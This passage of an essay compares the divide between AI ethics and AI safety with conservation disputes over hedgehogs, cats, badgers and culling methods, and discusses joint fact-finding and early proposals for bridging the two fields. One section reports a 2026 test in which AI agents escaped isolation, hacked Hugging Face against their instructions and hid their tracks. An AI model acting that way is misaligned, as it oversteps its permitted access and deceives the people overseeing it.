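Conflicting safeguards are probably the best place to begin. If a safety team tests its filter only against attackers, and an ethics team tests a different model only for bias, neither will notice that the filter has made the bias worse. Separation can do this harm even when there is no hostility between the teams. The last item is odd, because accountability is one of AI ethics' main subjects. Seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers discuss oversight, so the ethics researchers who care most about it may be the least inclined to work with AI safety, though with numbers this small the pattern may be chance.

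Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them. Their study, published in August 2026, found that technical researchers work across disciplines less than those who study AI's social effects or its governance. But the groups largely agreed about the dangers. When rating four scenarios, they put both biased decisions and human extinction among the higher risks. Interviewees mostly blamed the separation on practical obstacles, such as not knowing whom to ask.

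Money and careers also help keep the two communities apart. One interviewee said a computational paper cost under $1,000, while another needed about $300,000 for a study with human participants and lost the grant. A PhD student described slipping social questions into work that still had to look like ordinary AI research to a supervisor. None of these people was avoiding the other field out of dislike. However, Bo and colleagues found most of their participants through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which people who think the other camp is a fraud would probably avoid.

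### The scoping argument

Roytburg and Miller suspect that the distraction argument and the scoping argument keep the fields apart. In the scoping argument, engineers complain that AI ethics researchers ask for things nobody knows how to build.

Suppose a bank tells its engineers to build a just lending model. Of 100 applicants from one district, 80 would repay a loan, and of 100 from a poorer district, 50 would. A model that lent to exactly the people who would repay would make no mistakes, but it would approve 80% of one group and 50% of the other. To approve both groups at the same rate, the bank would have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who wouldn't. The engineers can build either model, but the instruction doesn't specify which.

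The argument is a fair reason to ask for detail, but a poor reason to ignore a whole field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI ethics researchers have worked extensively on the mathematics of this kind of trade-off. Some of the field's remedies also need no change to the model. For example, a bank could give applicants the right to appeal to a human loan officer.

AI safety has the same difficulty, since someone has to choose whose values a model should follow when people want incompatible things. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas add in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* (2024) that disadvantaged people sometimes learn to expect less than they should, so a model that gives them what they ask for may not serve them well.

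Some technical researchers think their own side is mainly at fault. One whom Bo and colleagues interviewed complained of an "obsession with a single metric" and said the resulting scores were arbitrary. This is nearly the opposite of the scoping argument, because the concern is that engineers can build towards a number that may not measure anything that matters.

Co-authorship records can't show whether either argument keeps people apart, because they don't include people's reasons for writing together or not.

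### Whether there are two camps at all

Both studies assume there are two communities to measure. Bristow and colleagues call this division a "false binary". They list many questions that divide people who think about AI, including whether it will soon do most paid work, whether the power of AI companies threatens democracy and whether open models will be dangerous. Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers, and two camps can account for only two of them. For example, someone could think that AI will soon be extremely capable, that a few companies have too much power and that open models are the remedy, and so fit neither camp's stereotype.

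Some observers count more than two groups. The essay on Schneier on Security describes three factions. According to *Measuring the Machine*, some people treat AI alignment as a third camp, while others place it under ethics or safety. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies instead of two sides. NPR illustrated it with pictures of Timnit Gebru and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as White House adviser David Sacks and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

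The number of camps matters because conflicts between groups tend to get worse when people's views on separate questions line up with their group, which political scientists call sorting. Where views are less sorted, there are more "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side about something and so make it more believable to their own. Bristow and colleagues worry that continued talk of two camps will make people feel they have to join one. If that happened, the division would harden as it did over compassionate conservation.

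Yet Bristow and colleagues also rely on the division into two camps. After challenging the stereotypes, they still find that the camps differ at root over how likely people are to lose control of AI. They also think the two differ in values, with AI safety trying to protect the greatest number of people and AI ethics putting the worst off first. They withheld some references and the names of everyone who had commented on drafts because the topic was so sensitive, which suggests that the conflict is more than a caricature.

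The design of the two studies makes it hard to see work that spans both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit that they assumed two fields for convenience. They left out "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research and is the most obvious place for the fields to overlap. Roytburg and Miller found that half of their regular authors were mixed, but then seem to have sorted them into two groups to calculate their 83.1% figure. The survey by Bo and colleagues let people describe themselves, and 77 of the 93 respondents named more than one research area.

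## Settling disputed facts together

Some disputes between allied movements involve a question that research could answer. But if each side relies on its own experts, neither has much reason to believe the other's results. In joint fact-finding, both sides plan the research together or agree in advance to accept its findings.

The Consensus Building Institute (2007), a group of American mediators, says people may disagree about science because they have too little information, mix up facts and values, or rely on "advocacy" science. A court can end such a dispute with a ruling, but the losers may still not believe the facts behind it.

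The parties first name the fact their choice depends on. Before measuring it, they agree who will do so and how, and what they will do about each possible result. According to the MIT Science Impact Collaborative's *Joint Fact-Finding*, they should commission experts whom everyone trusts and evaluate the findings together. They may still disagree because they hold different values.

Suppose the parties to a dispute over an island's rats ask whether fertility control could remove them in time to save the seabirds. They choose a biologist to test it on a nearby islet, and agree that the agency will use it if it works and poison the rats if it doesn't. Someone who believes that rats have a right not to be killed could not agree to the poisoning. Joint fact-finding can therefore settle a dispute only if each side could accept the action that would follow from every possible result.

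### Hedgehogs on the Uists

The Uists are low islands off the west coast of Scotland, where six species of wading birds nest in unusually large numbers. In 1974 somebody released a few hedgehogs on South Uist, apparently to control garden slugs. Hedgehogs are native to the Scottish mainland but not to these islands, and they eat the birds' eggs.

The evidence against the hedgehogs was strong. Jackson, Fuller and Campbell (2004), in *Long-term population changes among breeding shorebirds in the Outer Hebrides, Scotland*, compared surveys from 1983 and 2000. Wader numbers rose by 9% in the north, which had no hedgehogs, and fell by 39% in the south, which had many. In 1998 researchers also fenced off two large plots and removed the hedgehogs inside. Jackson (2003), in *Waders, hedgehogs and machair*, reported that eggs there were about 2.4 times as likely to hatch.

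Jackson also worked out why hedgehogs do so much damage when they get only 2–5% of their energy from eggs. A male walks about four kilometres a night and a female about two, and they probably notice a nest only within half a metre. With 30 hedgehogs in a square kilometre, they would cover nearly 9% of the ground every night. Actual losses for three of the species were about 5–7% of nests a day. Eggs are at risk for about 27 days, so at 6% a day only 19% of nests would escape.

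Hedgehogs did not cause every decline. Ringed plovers fell by 49% in the north without them, and oystercatchers increased everywhere.

Scottish Natural Heritage, the government's conservation agency, began killing hedgehogs in 2003 in partnership with the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB) and the Scottish Executive. They had considered moving the animals to the mainland but thought the hedgehogs would starve there. The Scottish Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (Scottish SPCA), an animal welfare charity, agreed and advised killing them humanely.

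Four other animal groups formed Uist Hedgehog Rescue and started catching hedgehogs before the cullers could. By early 2007 the rescuers had moved 756 to the mainland and the official project had killed 658, according to International Animal Rescue's *IAR welcomes the end of Uist hedgehog cull*. Both sides were removing hedgehogs from the islands, so neither had to persuade the other that the birds mattered. They disagreed about whether relocated hedgehogs would survive.

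Molony, Dowding and colleagues (2006), in *The effect of translocation and temporary captivity on wildlife rehabilitation success*, tested this in Bristol. In 2004 they released 43 Uist hedgehogs in suburban gardens and radio-tracked them and three comparison groups for eight weeks.

| Hedgehogs | Number | Survived eight weeks | Weight lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the Uists, after more than a month in captivity | 23 | 82% | 9% |
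| From the Uists, after less than six days in captivity | 20 | 41% | 33% |
| From a wildlife hospital | 20 | 73% | 13% |
| Already living in the same gardens | 20 | 95% | 5% |
| Living more than 3 km away | 26 | 64% | 10% |

The fear of starvation had some basis. Hedgehogs that researchers moved straight away lost a third of their weight, and more than half of them died. But those that had first spent a month in captivity did about as well as ordinary wild hedgehogs. The groups were small, but a difference in survival of 41 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

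The other study was less rigorous. Warwick et al. (2006), in *Survival and weight changes of hedgehogs (Erinaceus europaeus) translocated from the Hebrides*, followed 20 hedgehogs for a month in a country park near Irvine, on the Scottish mainland. They reported 80% survival, but this left out three animals that drowned or were killed by predators soon after release, one that died of a tumour and one that vanished on the first night. If the three early deaths are counted, survival was 67%. I think 67% is fairer, because an animal that doesn't know where the water is may drown as a result of the move.

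The two sides had not agreed who would do the research, so this was not really joint fact-finding. Animal charities paid for the Bristol study, and *Campaign wins reprieve for Uist hedgehogs* (Kelbie, 2007) credits Warwick's research to the British Hedgehog Preservation Society, which belonged to Uist Hedgehog Rescue. A sceptic could have called both studies advocacy science.

The studies worked anyway, probably because the Scottish SPCA had supported the cull for a reason that research could test. People take more notice when a former supporter of a policy changes its mind than when an opponent repeats an objection. The Scottish SPCA withdrew its support in February 2007, and about a week later the board of Scottish Natural Heritage ended the killing in favour of a relocation trial.

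The two sides had never agreed what survival rate would justify relocating hedgehogs instead of culling them. Someone who believes in a right not to be killed would choose relocation even at 41%, since a culled hedgehog has no chance. Someone who cares about total suffering would need to know how the other 59% died, because starving for weeks may be worse than a quick death by injection. With the 82% figure, the two sides didn't have to settle this question.

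Relocation didn't make the work slower. At first, fieldworkers removed hedgehogs only outside the breeding season, for about three and a half months a year, to avoid orphaning the young. They later learned to recognise pregnant females and find dependent young, and from 2012 they could work all year. They also brought back sniffer dogs, which they had stopped using for a long time while lawyers worked out whether a hunting ban applied. Year-round work cut the shortest estimated time for clearing the islands from 30 years to five.

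The birds have gained much less from the agreement than the hedgehogs have. On North Uist, the team caught eight hedgehogs in 2016 and one in 2017, which protects the waders that were doing best. Hedgehogs remain on Benbecula and South Uist, where the waders declined most. The project's staff estimated that clearing those islands would take another five to ten years and cost between £3.5 million and £5 million.

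The cooperation, at least, has lasted. RSPB Scotland and the Scottish SPCA are now working with the conservation agency, since renamed NatureScot, to remove the hedgehogs from Benbecula and then South Uist. According to RSPB's *Pioneering project to help save Uist nature receives vital boost*, the partners have £97,840 to plan where to release the animals without harming the hedgehogs already on the mainland. The partners still describe severe declines in the islands' birds.

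Hedgehogs also had advantages that most unwanted animals lack. They are popular, and people on the mainland were glad to have them because their numbers there are falling. Jackson noted that when American mink reached the Uists, large-scale killing began within months. Grey squirrels fared no better in Italy, where officials rejected shipping them back to North America.

### Counting cats in Washington

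Washington, D.C. quarrelled over cats before anyone had counted them. In 2015 its environment department proposed to reassess the city's policy of catching stray cats, neutering them and returning them to the street. Bird and wildlife groups agreed with the department, as did the animal rights group PETA, which thought that cats suffer outdoors, the Washington City Paper reported. Alley Cat Allies, a group that defends neutering programmes, counted more than 12,000 objectors. In December 2016 the city council unanimously removed every mention of cats from a wildlife bill.

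The DC Cat Count began in 2018 and took three years. The Humane Rescue Alliance, which runs the city's animal shelters and neutering programme, worked on it with the Humane Society of the United States, the Smithsonian Conservation Biology Institute and independent biologists. The count cost $1.5 million, which came from animal welfare groups, pet charities and a private donor, according to Faunalytics' *Counting Cats To Enhance Programs And Bridge Divides*. The Smithsonian led the outdoor research. Without its involvement, conservationists could have dismissed the result as the work of cat lovers.

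The team combined several methods:

- They put motion-activated cameras at 1,530 sites for 15 days each, which produced about 1.2 million photographs of cats and 4 million of other animals.
- They walked 88 routes, more than 300 miles in all, and wrote down every cat they saw.
- They asked 2,600 residents online how many cats they fed at least once a week.
- They studied shelter records for nearly 15,000 cats.

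WellBeing International's *Considering Cats* (2022) gives the final estimates.

| | Always indoors | Sometimes outdoors | Always outdoors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned cats | 104,443 | 72,912 | 19,706 | 197,062 |
| Unowned cats | 0 | 0 | 6,533 | 6,533 |

Only about 3% of Washington's cats had no owner. Scott Loss and his co-authors had blamed ownerless cats for most of the birds that cats kill nationally, so the low figure helped the cat advocates. But the city also had almost 73,000 pet cats that sometimes went outside, eleven times the number of unowned cats. If many of these pets hunt, keeping them indoors may save more birds than anything people do about strays. Cat advocates and conservationists could both support keeping pets indoors.

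But the low figure depends heavily on the definition of a stray. The survey treated anyone who regularly fed a cat as its guardian, even if the cat lived in an alley. If we count every cat that is always outdoors as a stray, there are 26,239 strays, four times as many. The two sides had agreed on how to count cats, but deciding which ones are strays partly means deciding who is responsible for them.

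The total is also uncertain. A 2016 survey by the American Veterinary Medical Association estimated 53,000 pet cats in the city, about a quarter of the new figure. Online surveys tend to produce higher numbers, and two neighbours who feed the same cat might both report it.

The team found few cats in the city's large parks. WellBeing International concluded that cats probably do little harm to wildlife in natural areas. In December 2022, an item on DCist's *d.c. cat count* page about later research on where cats and wildlife are likely to meet called cats "cold-blooded killers". Both could be right, since cats may kill little wildlife in the parks and still kill a lot of birds in back gardens.

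People on the project came to trust each other. In a radio report by WOSU (2018), Bill McShea of the Smithsonian said that working together had been quite unlike arguing with strangers online, and Lauren Lipsey of the Humane Rescue Alliance agreed. But they were speaking in the project's first year, when there were no results to disagree about. *Estimates of Domestic Cats in Urban Areas Using Interdisciplinary Science* (Flockhart, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022), which McShea and Lipsey later wrote with others from both fields, is better evidence because it shows that they still trusted each other after the results came in.

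Any effect outside the project is hard to find. The Humane Rescue Alliance still neuters and returns cats, and D.C. Code's *Control of specific species* still requires the city's rules to follow that policy. Faunalytics's list of partners includes neither Alley Cat Allies nor the American Bird Conservancy, which were on opposite sides in 2015. The wider dispute also continued, and *A moral panic over cats* appeared while the project's cameras were still running.

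The count came too late to affect the council's decision, and nobody had said what number of cats would justify keeping or changing the policy. The city is now revising its wildlife plan for the first time since 2015, and the environment department expected to ask for public comments from May 2026, according to DOEE's *District of Columbia Wildlife Action Plan*. That revision is the first good opportunity to use the count.

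### The badger trial

In Britain, evidence that both sides accepted did not make a dispute over badgers easier to settle. Badgers can infect cattle with tuberculosis, so from 1998 the government ran a trial in 30 areas of about 100 square kilometres each. Staff killed badgers repeatedly in ten areas, killed them only where cattle had fallen ill in another ten, and left them alone in the last ten.

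Tuberculosis in cattle fell by about 23% where staff culled badgers repeatedly. But it rose by about 25% in a ring two kilometres wide around these areas, probably because the surviving badgers wandered further. In 2007 the independent scientists who oversaw the trial concluded that culling could make no meaningful contribution to controlling the disease. A few months later the government's chief scientific adviser, David King, concluded from the same results that culling could help control it.

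Larger culls do better partly because the surrounding ring, where culling increases disease, grows more slowly than the culled area. A two-kilometre ring around a circle of 100 square kilometres covers about 83 square kilometres. If the disease is equally common everywhere, culling inside that circle prevents only slightly more disease than it causes in the ring. Around a circle of 300 square kilometres, the ring covers about 135, so culling prevents about twice as much as it causes. King favoured large culls, while the scientists who oversaw the trial also asked whether such culls would be practical and worth their cost.

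Ministers decided against culling in 2008, but a new government started it in 2013, and shooters and trappers have since killed more than 200,000 badgers. Supporters cite the fall in disease inside the culled areas, and opponents cite the scientists' conclusion. The trial measured the effects well, but nobody had agreed beforehand how large a benefit, over how large an area, would justify killing the badgers.

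### The International AI Safety Report

AI's closest equivalent to these projects is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and its 2025 predecessor. The countries at the UK's 2023 summit on AI safety commissioned the series. Yoshua Bengio, whom the Future of Life Institute consulted on the pause letter, leads it. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The independent experts had the final say over the text.

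The advisers have included people on both sides of the public dispute. Geoffrey Hinton signed the 2023 statement on extinction and Arvind Narayanan wrote against it, but both advised on the 2025 edition. The chair has campaigned for a pause, which may still put off some critics.

The contributors recorded their disagreements as a range of opinion. In the 2025 edition, they wrote that some experts thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition describes several possible paths for AI up to 2030, from a plateau to faster progress. Progress has been so rapid since that edition came out in February that a plateau now looks the least likely.

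This is an honest way to report a disagreement, but it leaves out what evidence would change the experts' minds. Readers learn that opinion varies, but not whether the optimists would be worried by an AI that disobeyed its developers once or only by one that did so repeatedly.

The International AI Safety Report covers bias less than it used to. The 2025 edition had sections on biased AI systems, privacy, copyright, the environment and the concentration of the AI market. The 2026 edition concentrates on what it calls emerging risks, and none of its sections on particular risks is about discrimination. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* mentions "automation bias", but this means people's habit of trusting a machine too much. An AI ethics researcher could fairly object that the report left out discrimination because it is already happening.

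The 2026 report handles labour better, finding no fall in total employment so far but less demand for early-career workers in fields that AI affects. It classes labour market disruption as a risk to society as a whole, alongside the risk that relying on AI weakens people's ability to make their own decisions. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how much further the changes will go.

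The experts summarise existing research instead of commissioning new tests, and they make no policy recommendations. That probably makes it easier for so many governments to support the work. But no government has committed to any particular action if the evidence becomes more worrying.

### Did the events of 2026 change minds?

*AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 and worked together to hack Hugging Face, even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Their instructions forbade them to go online, and they tried to cover their tracks. The incident showed everyone that AI systems can coordinate, disobey and try to conceal what they have done, although it happened during a test and not in ordinary use.

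Phillips wrote in the socialist magazine Jacobin, partly in response to Senator Bernie Sanders, who supports a ban on superintelligence. Many of the magazine's readers would have heard warnings about extinction dismissed as criti-hype. Phillips accepts that companies exaggerate but thinks the dangers are real, and he wants to confront them through unions and government regulation. He also objects to treating whistleblowers as "tech bros".

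Jacobin published three other articles on the subject that month, which are useful to compare because their writers all had the same news to consider. In *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Garrison Lovely treats mass unemployment and threats to security as parts of one problem, the concentrated power of the AI industry. He had argued in the magazine in 2024 that people on the left should take extinction seriously, so his concern predates the events of 2026.

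Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that people inside AI companies talk about extinction to make their work seem important enough to deserve enormous investment. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), thinks AI is already doing so much damage that we needn't wait for a catastrophe. He adds that exaggerating AI's abilities has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready.

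Writers elsewhere also kept their positions. Grossman (2026) thinks that the harms of AI are "widespread and multiplying" but that none involves a machine that kills everyone (*The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*). The science writer Philip Ball blames the AI industry for the story that AI could destroy humanity (*We're all going to die, but not from AI*).

The break-in couldn't have refuted most of these arguments. Seymour's is about motives, and Marcetic's is mainly about priorities. Grossman could accept every detail of the break-in and still regard it as a serious crime that is far less serious than extinction. Marcetic's point about exaggeration is easier to test. It is weaker than it would have been two years ago because AI can now do much more, but it isn't wrong, since a system that hacks well may still give a patient bad advice.

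We can't tell what most people think from a handful of articles. Surveys of researchers would be better, but the largest one came before these events. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They had asked a smaller group many of the same questions in 2022. In both years the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, was 5%.

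ChatGPT appeared in the year between the two surveys, and AI progressed surprisingly fast. As a result, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median estimate of the danger did not change. The same may have happened in 2026, though only a repeat of the survey could establish that.

A more direct experiment also changed people's views very little. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them skilled forecasters, for eight weeks of reading and discussion. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

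They did identify evidence that would matter to both groups, such as independent evaluators finding that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The 2026 break-in provides some of that evidence, since the agents escaped and tried to hide what they were doing. Asking the same 22 people again would be worthwhile.

The institute's experiment was about the probability of catastrophe, which is not the main complaint of AI ethics researchers. They and AI safety researchers could work together to test the distraction argument's claim about officials' time. They could choose some regulators that have set up units for advanced AI and some that haven't, and count the discrimination cases each brought before and after the units were set up. Both sides would agree on the list of regulators and on who does the counting. If cases fell at the regulators with new units, AI safety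 funders would pay for more enforcement, and if they didn't, critics would stop making the claim.

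## Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

The people who moved hedgehogs off the Uists never agreed on why they were doing it, and they did not have to settle how much a hedgehog's life is worth.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized". One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. Some people think we have duties to species, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. One law can satisfy all of them. People usually reach such agreements by discussing particular cases and leaving out the principle that divides them. But the disagreement returns whenever a case depends on that principle.

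### Scoring how an animal dies

Australian farmers, officials and animal charities have an agreement like this about pest control. In 2003 RSPCA Australia and two other bodies held a workshop in Melbourne, where participants complained that they had no objective way to take welfare into account when choosing a control method. According to *A model for assessing the relative humaneness of pest animal control methods* (Sharp and Saunders, 2011), people saw this gap as a threat to pest control itself. So a farmer who wanted to keep baiting foxes and a vet who hated to see them suffer could both want a way to measure suffering. In 2008 a second workshop, which included both Animals Australia and NSW Farmers, accepted a draft of the model. RSPCA Australia and the Vertebrate Pests Committee, a government body, endorsed the published version, according to NSW Department of Primary Industries' *Humaneness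 calculator raises the bar for pest animal control*.

The model gives each method a number from 1 (no harm) to 8 for what the animal goes through before it dies, and a letter for the death itself. A panel first grades the harm before death from none to extreme under five headings: hunger and thirst, exposure to heat or cold, injury and disease, restricted behaviour, and mental distress. The grade for distress usually becomes the overall grade, because an animal feels the other harms as distress. The panel then combines the overall grade with how long the harm lasts. Moderate harm scores 3 if it lasts seconds, 5 if it lasts hours and 7 if it lasts weeks.

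The letter depends on how much the animal suffers once the killing method takes effect and how long it takes to lose consciousness. The letters run from A, for no suffering, to H, for extreme suffering that lasts days.

A wild dog may wait up to 24 hours in a padded foothold trap. The panel rated this as moderate harm lasting hours, which scores 5. If the trapper then shoots the dog in the head, the approach causes mild distress and death takes seconds, which scores B. Some trappers who can't check their traps every day put strychnine on the jaws instead. A dog that chews it usually dies within an hour or two, after violent convulsions, which scores G.

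| Animal | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wild dog | Padded foothold trap, then a shot to the head | 5B |
| Wild dog | The same trap with strychnine | 5G |
| Fox | Bait containing the poison 1080 | 1E–1F |
| Fox | Cage trap, then a shot | 4B |
| Rat or mouse | Bait that stops blood from clotting | 1F–1G |
| Rat or mouse | Snap trap | 1B |

The two dog traps are easy to compare because only the letter differs. Comparing the two ways of killing foxes is harder, because a fox that eats 1080 may notice nothing for several hours and then suffer badly for an hour or two, while a caged fox is frightened for longer but dies quickly. Sharp and Saunders give no rule for weighing the number against the letter, so people who agree on both scores can still disagree about which death is worse.

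The type of poison used on Anacapa scores 1F–1G, so a snap trap would have been much kinder to each rat. But the park service had already tried traps and poison on the eastern islet and given up. The model can't determine which method to use in such a case because it measures only humaneness. Its scores don't account for how many animals a method kills. The model also assumes that operators follow best practice, and the panel's assessment of dog traps left out any pups that starve as a result.

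Baker, Sharp and Macdonald (2016), in *Assessing Animal Welfare Impacts*, found some of the model's rankings counter-intuitive and suggested refining its time scales, which count both a two-hour and a 20-hour death as "hours". They also thought the model could help opposing groups agree on how much harm each method does. The New Zealand Ministry for Primary Industries has had researchers apply the model to the country's pest control tools.

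The clearest sign of a change in practice is Australia's 2016 approval of baits for wild dogs and foxes containing a new poison, PAPP, which stops the blood carrying oxygen. Sharp and Saunders had written that trappers urgently needed a replacement for strychnine and named PAPP as one candidate. But scientists had been working on PAPP before the panel met, so its approval can't be due to the scores alone.

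### Seven questions from Vancouver

In July 2015 the University of British Columbia and the British Columbia SPCA, an animal charity, brought experts to Vancouver for two days to discuss when and how people should control wildlife. BC SPCA's list of participants includes Gregg Howald of Island Conservation, who had worked on the Anacapa eradication, and Daniel Ramp, a leading supporter of compassionate conservation. Ngaio Beausoleil also took part. *International consensus principles for ethical wildlife control* (Dubois, Fenwick and colleagues, 2017) sets out the group's seven principles.

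BC SPCA later reworded the principles as questions. The table applies them to Anacapa, and the answers are one reading of the evidence.

| Question | Poisoning the rats on Anacapa |
|---|---|
| Could people solve the problem by changing their own behaviour? | No, the rats were already there |
| Is the harm serious enough? | Yes, predators were taking half the murrelets' nests |
| Is the aim clear and achievable, and will anyone monitor it? | Yes |
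| Does the method cause the least suffering to the fewest animals? | Doubtful, because the poison is slow and also killed native birds |
| Have decision-makers considered community values as well as science? | Partly, since opponents had to go to court |
| Is it part of a long-term plan? | Yes |
| Does the decision rest on the facts of the case and not on a label such as "pest"? | Yes |

The plan to shoot barred owls does worse on the third question, because new owls keep flying in.

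The seven questions do not cover whether people may ever kill an animal to save a species, which is probably why Ramp and Howald could both sign. Howald could answer the questions and go ahead with a careful eradication, and Ramp could use them to stop a careless one. The Fur-Bearers, a Canadian charity that protects fur-bearing animals, promotes the same questions in *Ethical Wildlife Control*, but adds that the aim should always be coexistence, "not control of wildlife".

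Few organisations have made the principles binding. *From Canada to Scotland* (Moneagle, 2023) reports that BC SPCA accredits pest control companies against them and periodically audits the companies. Parks Canada has also reportedly used them in planning eradications. In 2022 Colin Smyth, a member of the Scottish Parliament, proposed building them into the government's approach to wildlife, and the minister said she agreed with much of them. But the next wildlife law, the Hunting with Dogs (Scotland) Act 2023, does not mention them. It also leaves rats and mice out of its definition of a wild mammal, so people can still hunt them with any number of dogs, which is hard to reconcile with judging each case on its facts.

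Later that year the Scottish Animal Welfare Commission (2023), which advises the government, suggested applying the seven principles. NatureScot updated its position on wildlife welfare in May 2026 without naming the principles.

The principles did not prevent the quarrel over compassionate conservation either. Ramp co-signed the "first, do no harm" article a year after the principles came out, and none of the movement's best-known critics had attended the Vancouver forum. The five organisations that endorsed the forum's report, including the RSPCA and the Born Free Foundation, all work on animal welfare. Many conservationists may therefore see the principles as the animal welfare side's document, even though Howald helped write them.

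### Whether humane rules make killing respectable

The main objection to such rules comes from people who oppose the killing itself. Animal People Forum's *Rather Than Kill Animals “Softly,” Don’t Kill Them At All* welcomes the Vancouver principles as essential guidelines but argues that killing animals humanely for conservation is still inhumane. One worry is that a good score may reassure people who would otherwise have protested. Sharp and Saunders give this some support, since they told anxious pest controllers that the ranking was "an enabler not an inhibitor" and assumed that control was necessary.

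The seriousness of the objection depends partly on whether death itself harms an animal. *I Am a Compassionate Conservation Welfare Scientist* identifies this as a possibly irreconcilable difference between conservation welfare and compassionate conservation. Beausoleil explains that conservation welfare judges an action by its consequences and counts only what a sentient animal can feel before it permanently loses consciousness. On this view, a painless death does not harm the animal, and killing a stranded whale that is unlikely to survive may be a kindness. Compassionate conservation gives more weight to the character and intentions of the person acting, and its supporters usually regard killing as a harm in itself.

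NatureScot takes the conservation welfare view, since it holds that how an animal dies is a welfare issue but the death itself is not. People who share that view can see a painless cull as a success, while those who think death is a harm can accept it at most as the lesser evil. They also have good reason to fear that calling one cull humane will make the next easier to approve.

Beausoleil uses conservation welfare to criticize existing conservation practice. She rejects Hayward and colleagues' claim that professionals nearly always kill animals more humanely than predators do, noting that much pest control in New Zealand relies on poisons that cause intense and prolonged suffering. She wants to end the legal exemptions that deny "pests" protection from cruelty. She also says officials often assume that a cull is needed without examining the case for it.

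The objection is therefore stronger against the humaneness model, which applies only after someone has decided to kill, than against the Vancouver principles, which address whether the harm justifies acting at all. The best test would be to compare how many animals agencies killed before and after adopting either tool, but nobody seems to have done this.

### Fertility control

Contraception sometimes lets people avoid the choice. Many South African elephants live in small fenced reserves, where their numbers typically grow by 8–10% a year. Other reserves have little room for more elephants, and the public dislikes culling. The alternative is a vaccine made from a protein in pigs' eggs, which makes a female's immune system block fertilisation. Crews deliver it by dart, usually from a helicopter. According to Humane World for Animals' *Reducing human elephant conflict*, crews have treated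 more than 1,700 wild females in 50 reserves.

The best-known reserve is Makalali, where treatment began in 2000. Live Science's *Elephant Contraception?*, an opinion article, reported that the number of elephants had risen from about 50 to 83, compared with a projected 159 without the vaccine. Humane Society International's *Immunocontraception in African Elephants* adds that growth stopped for some years before managers chose to allow 2–3%. Humane Society International campaigns for the vaccine, and the 159 is a projection, but the gap between 83 and 159 is unlikely to come from projection error alone.

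The vaccine prevents births but does not remove elephants, which can live for decades. It therefore suits a reserve that will soon have too many elephants better than one that already does. *Implementing immunocontraception in free-ranging African elephants at Makalali conservancy* makes the same point about starting early. Elephants without calves behave differently, so managers also have to consider family life. Druce, Mackey and Slotow (2011), in *How Immunocontraception Can Contribute to Elephant Management in Small, Enclosed Reserves*, modelled a plan that treats females in rotation, so that each still has calves, but less often.

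The main drawback is that females need regular boosters, so the darting never ends. A reserve with 20 breeding females needs about 20 darts a year. Kruger National Park does not use the vaccine. If it had 25,000 elephants and 30% were females of breeding age, crews would have to find and dart 7,500 a year, more than four times the total treated so far in all 50 reserves.

Squirrels die younger than elephants, so sterilising them reduces their numbers sooner, but somebody has to catch and operate on each one. *Fertility Control for Wildlife*, a review of European work, mentions the sterilisation of grey squirrels in an Italian city park only as an isolated case. Even if grey squirrels were only a tenth as dense across their 2010 range in Piedmont as they were in Racconigi Park, sterilising them would have taken about 47,000 operations. Sterilisation could have worked in the 1950s, when the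 squirrels lived around a single park.

Contraception also doesn't satisfy everyone who objects to interfering with wild animals. *Fertility Control and the Welfare of Free-Roaming Horses and Burros* repeats criteria from 1991, under which an ideal wildlife contraceptive is safe, effective, cheap and deliverable from a distance, and changes behaviour as little as possible. It accepts that any contraceptive changes the life of an animal that would otherwise have had young. Most people who oppose culling would still much prefer contraception to shooting.

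### Early proposals to bridge the AI divide

Academics were proposing working agreements on AI well before the public quarrel of 2023. In 2018 Seth Baum, who runs a think tank on global catastrophes, described a dispute between "presentists" and "futurists". He suggested that they join forces as "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, against "intellectualists", who build it for its intellectual interest. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that dividing near-term from long-term concerns was a mistake because the two are closely connected.

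Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone went further in 2020 and argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate questions: whether a researcher studies present or future AI, whether its effects will come soon or much later, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Someone studying how today's recommendation software might damage democracy over 30 years is working on present technology and distant effects, so neither label fits.

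In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea directly, proposing that the two communities cooperate on selected policies both wanted while keeping their separate reasons. This was the most practical of the four proposals because it didn't require anyone to change their mind about the probability of catastrophe.

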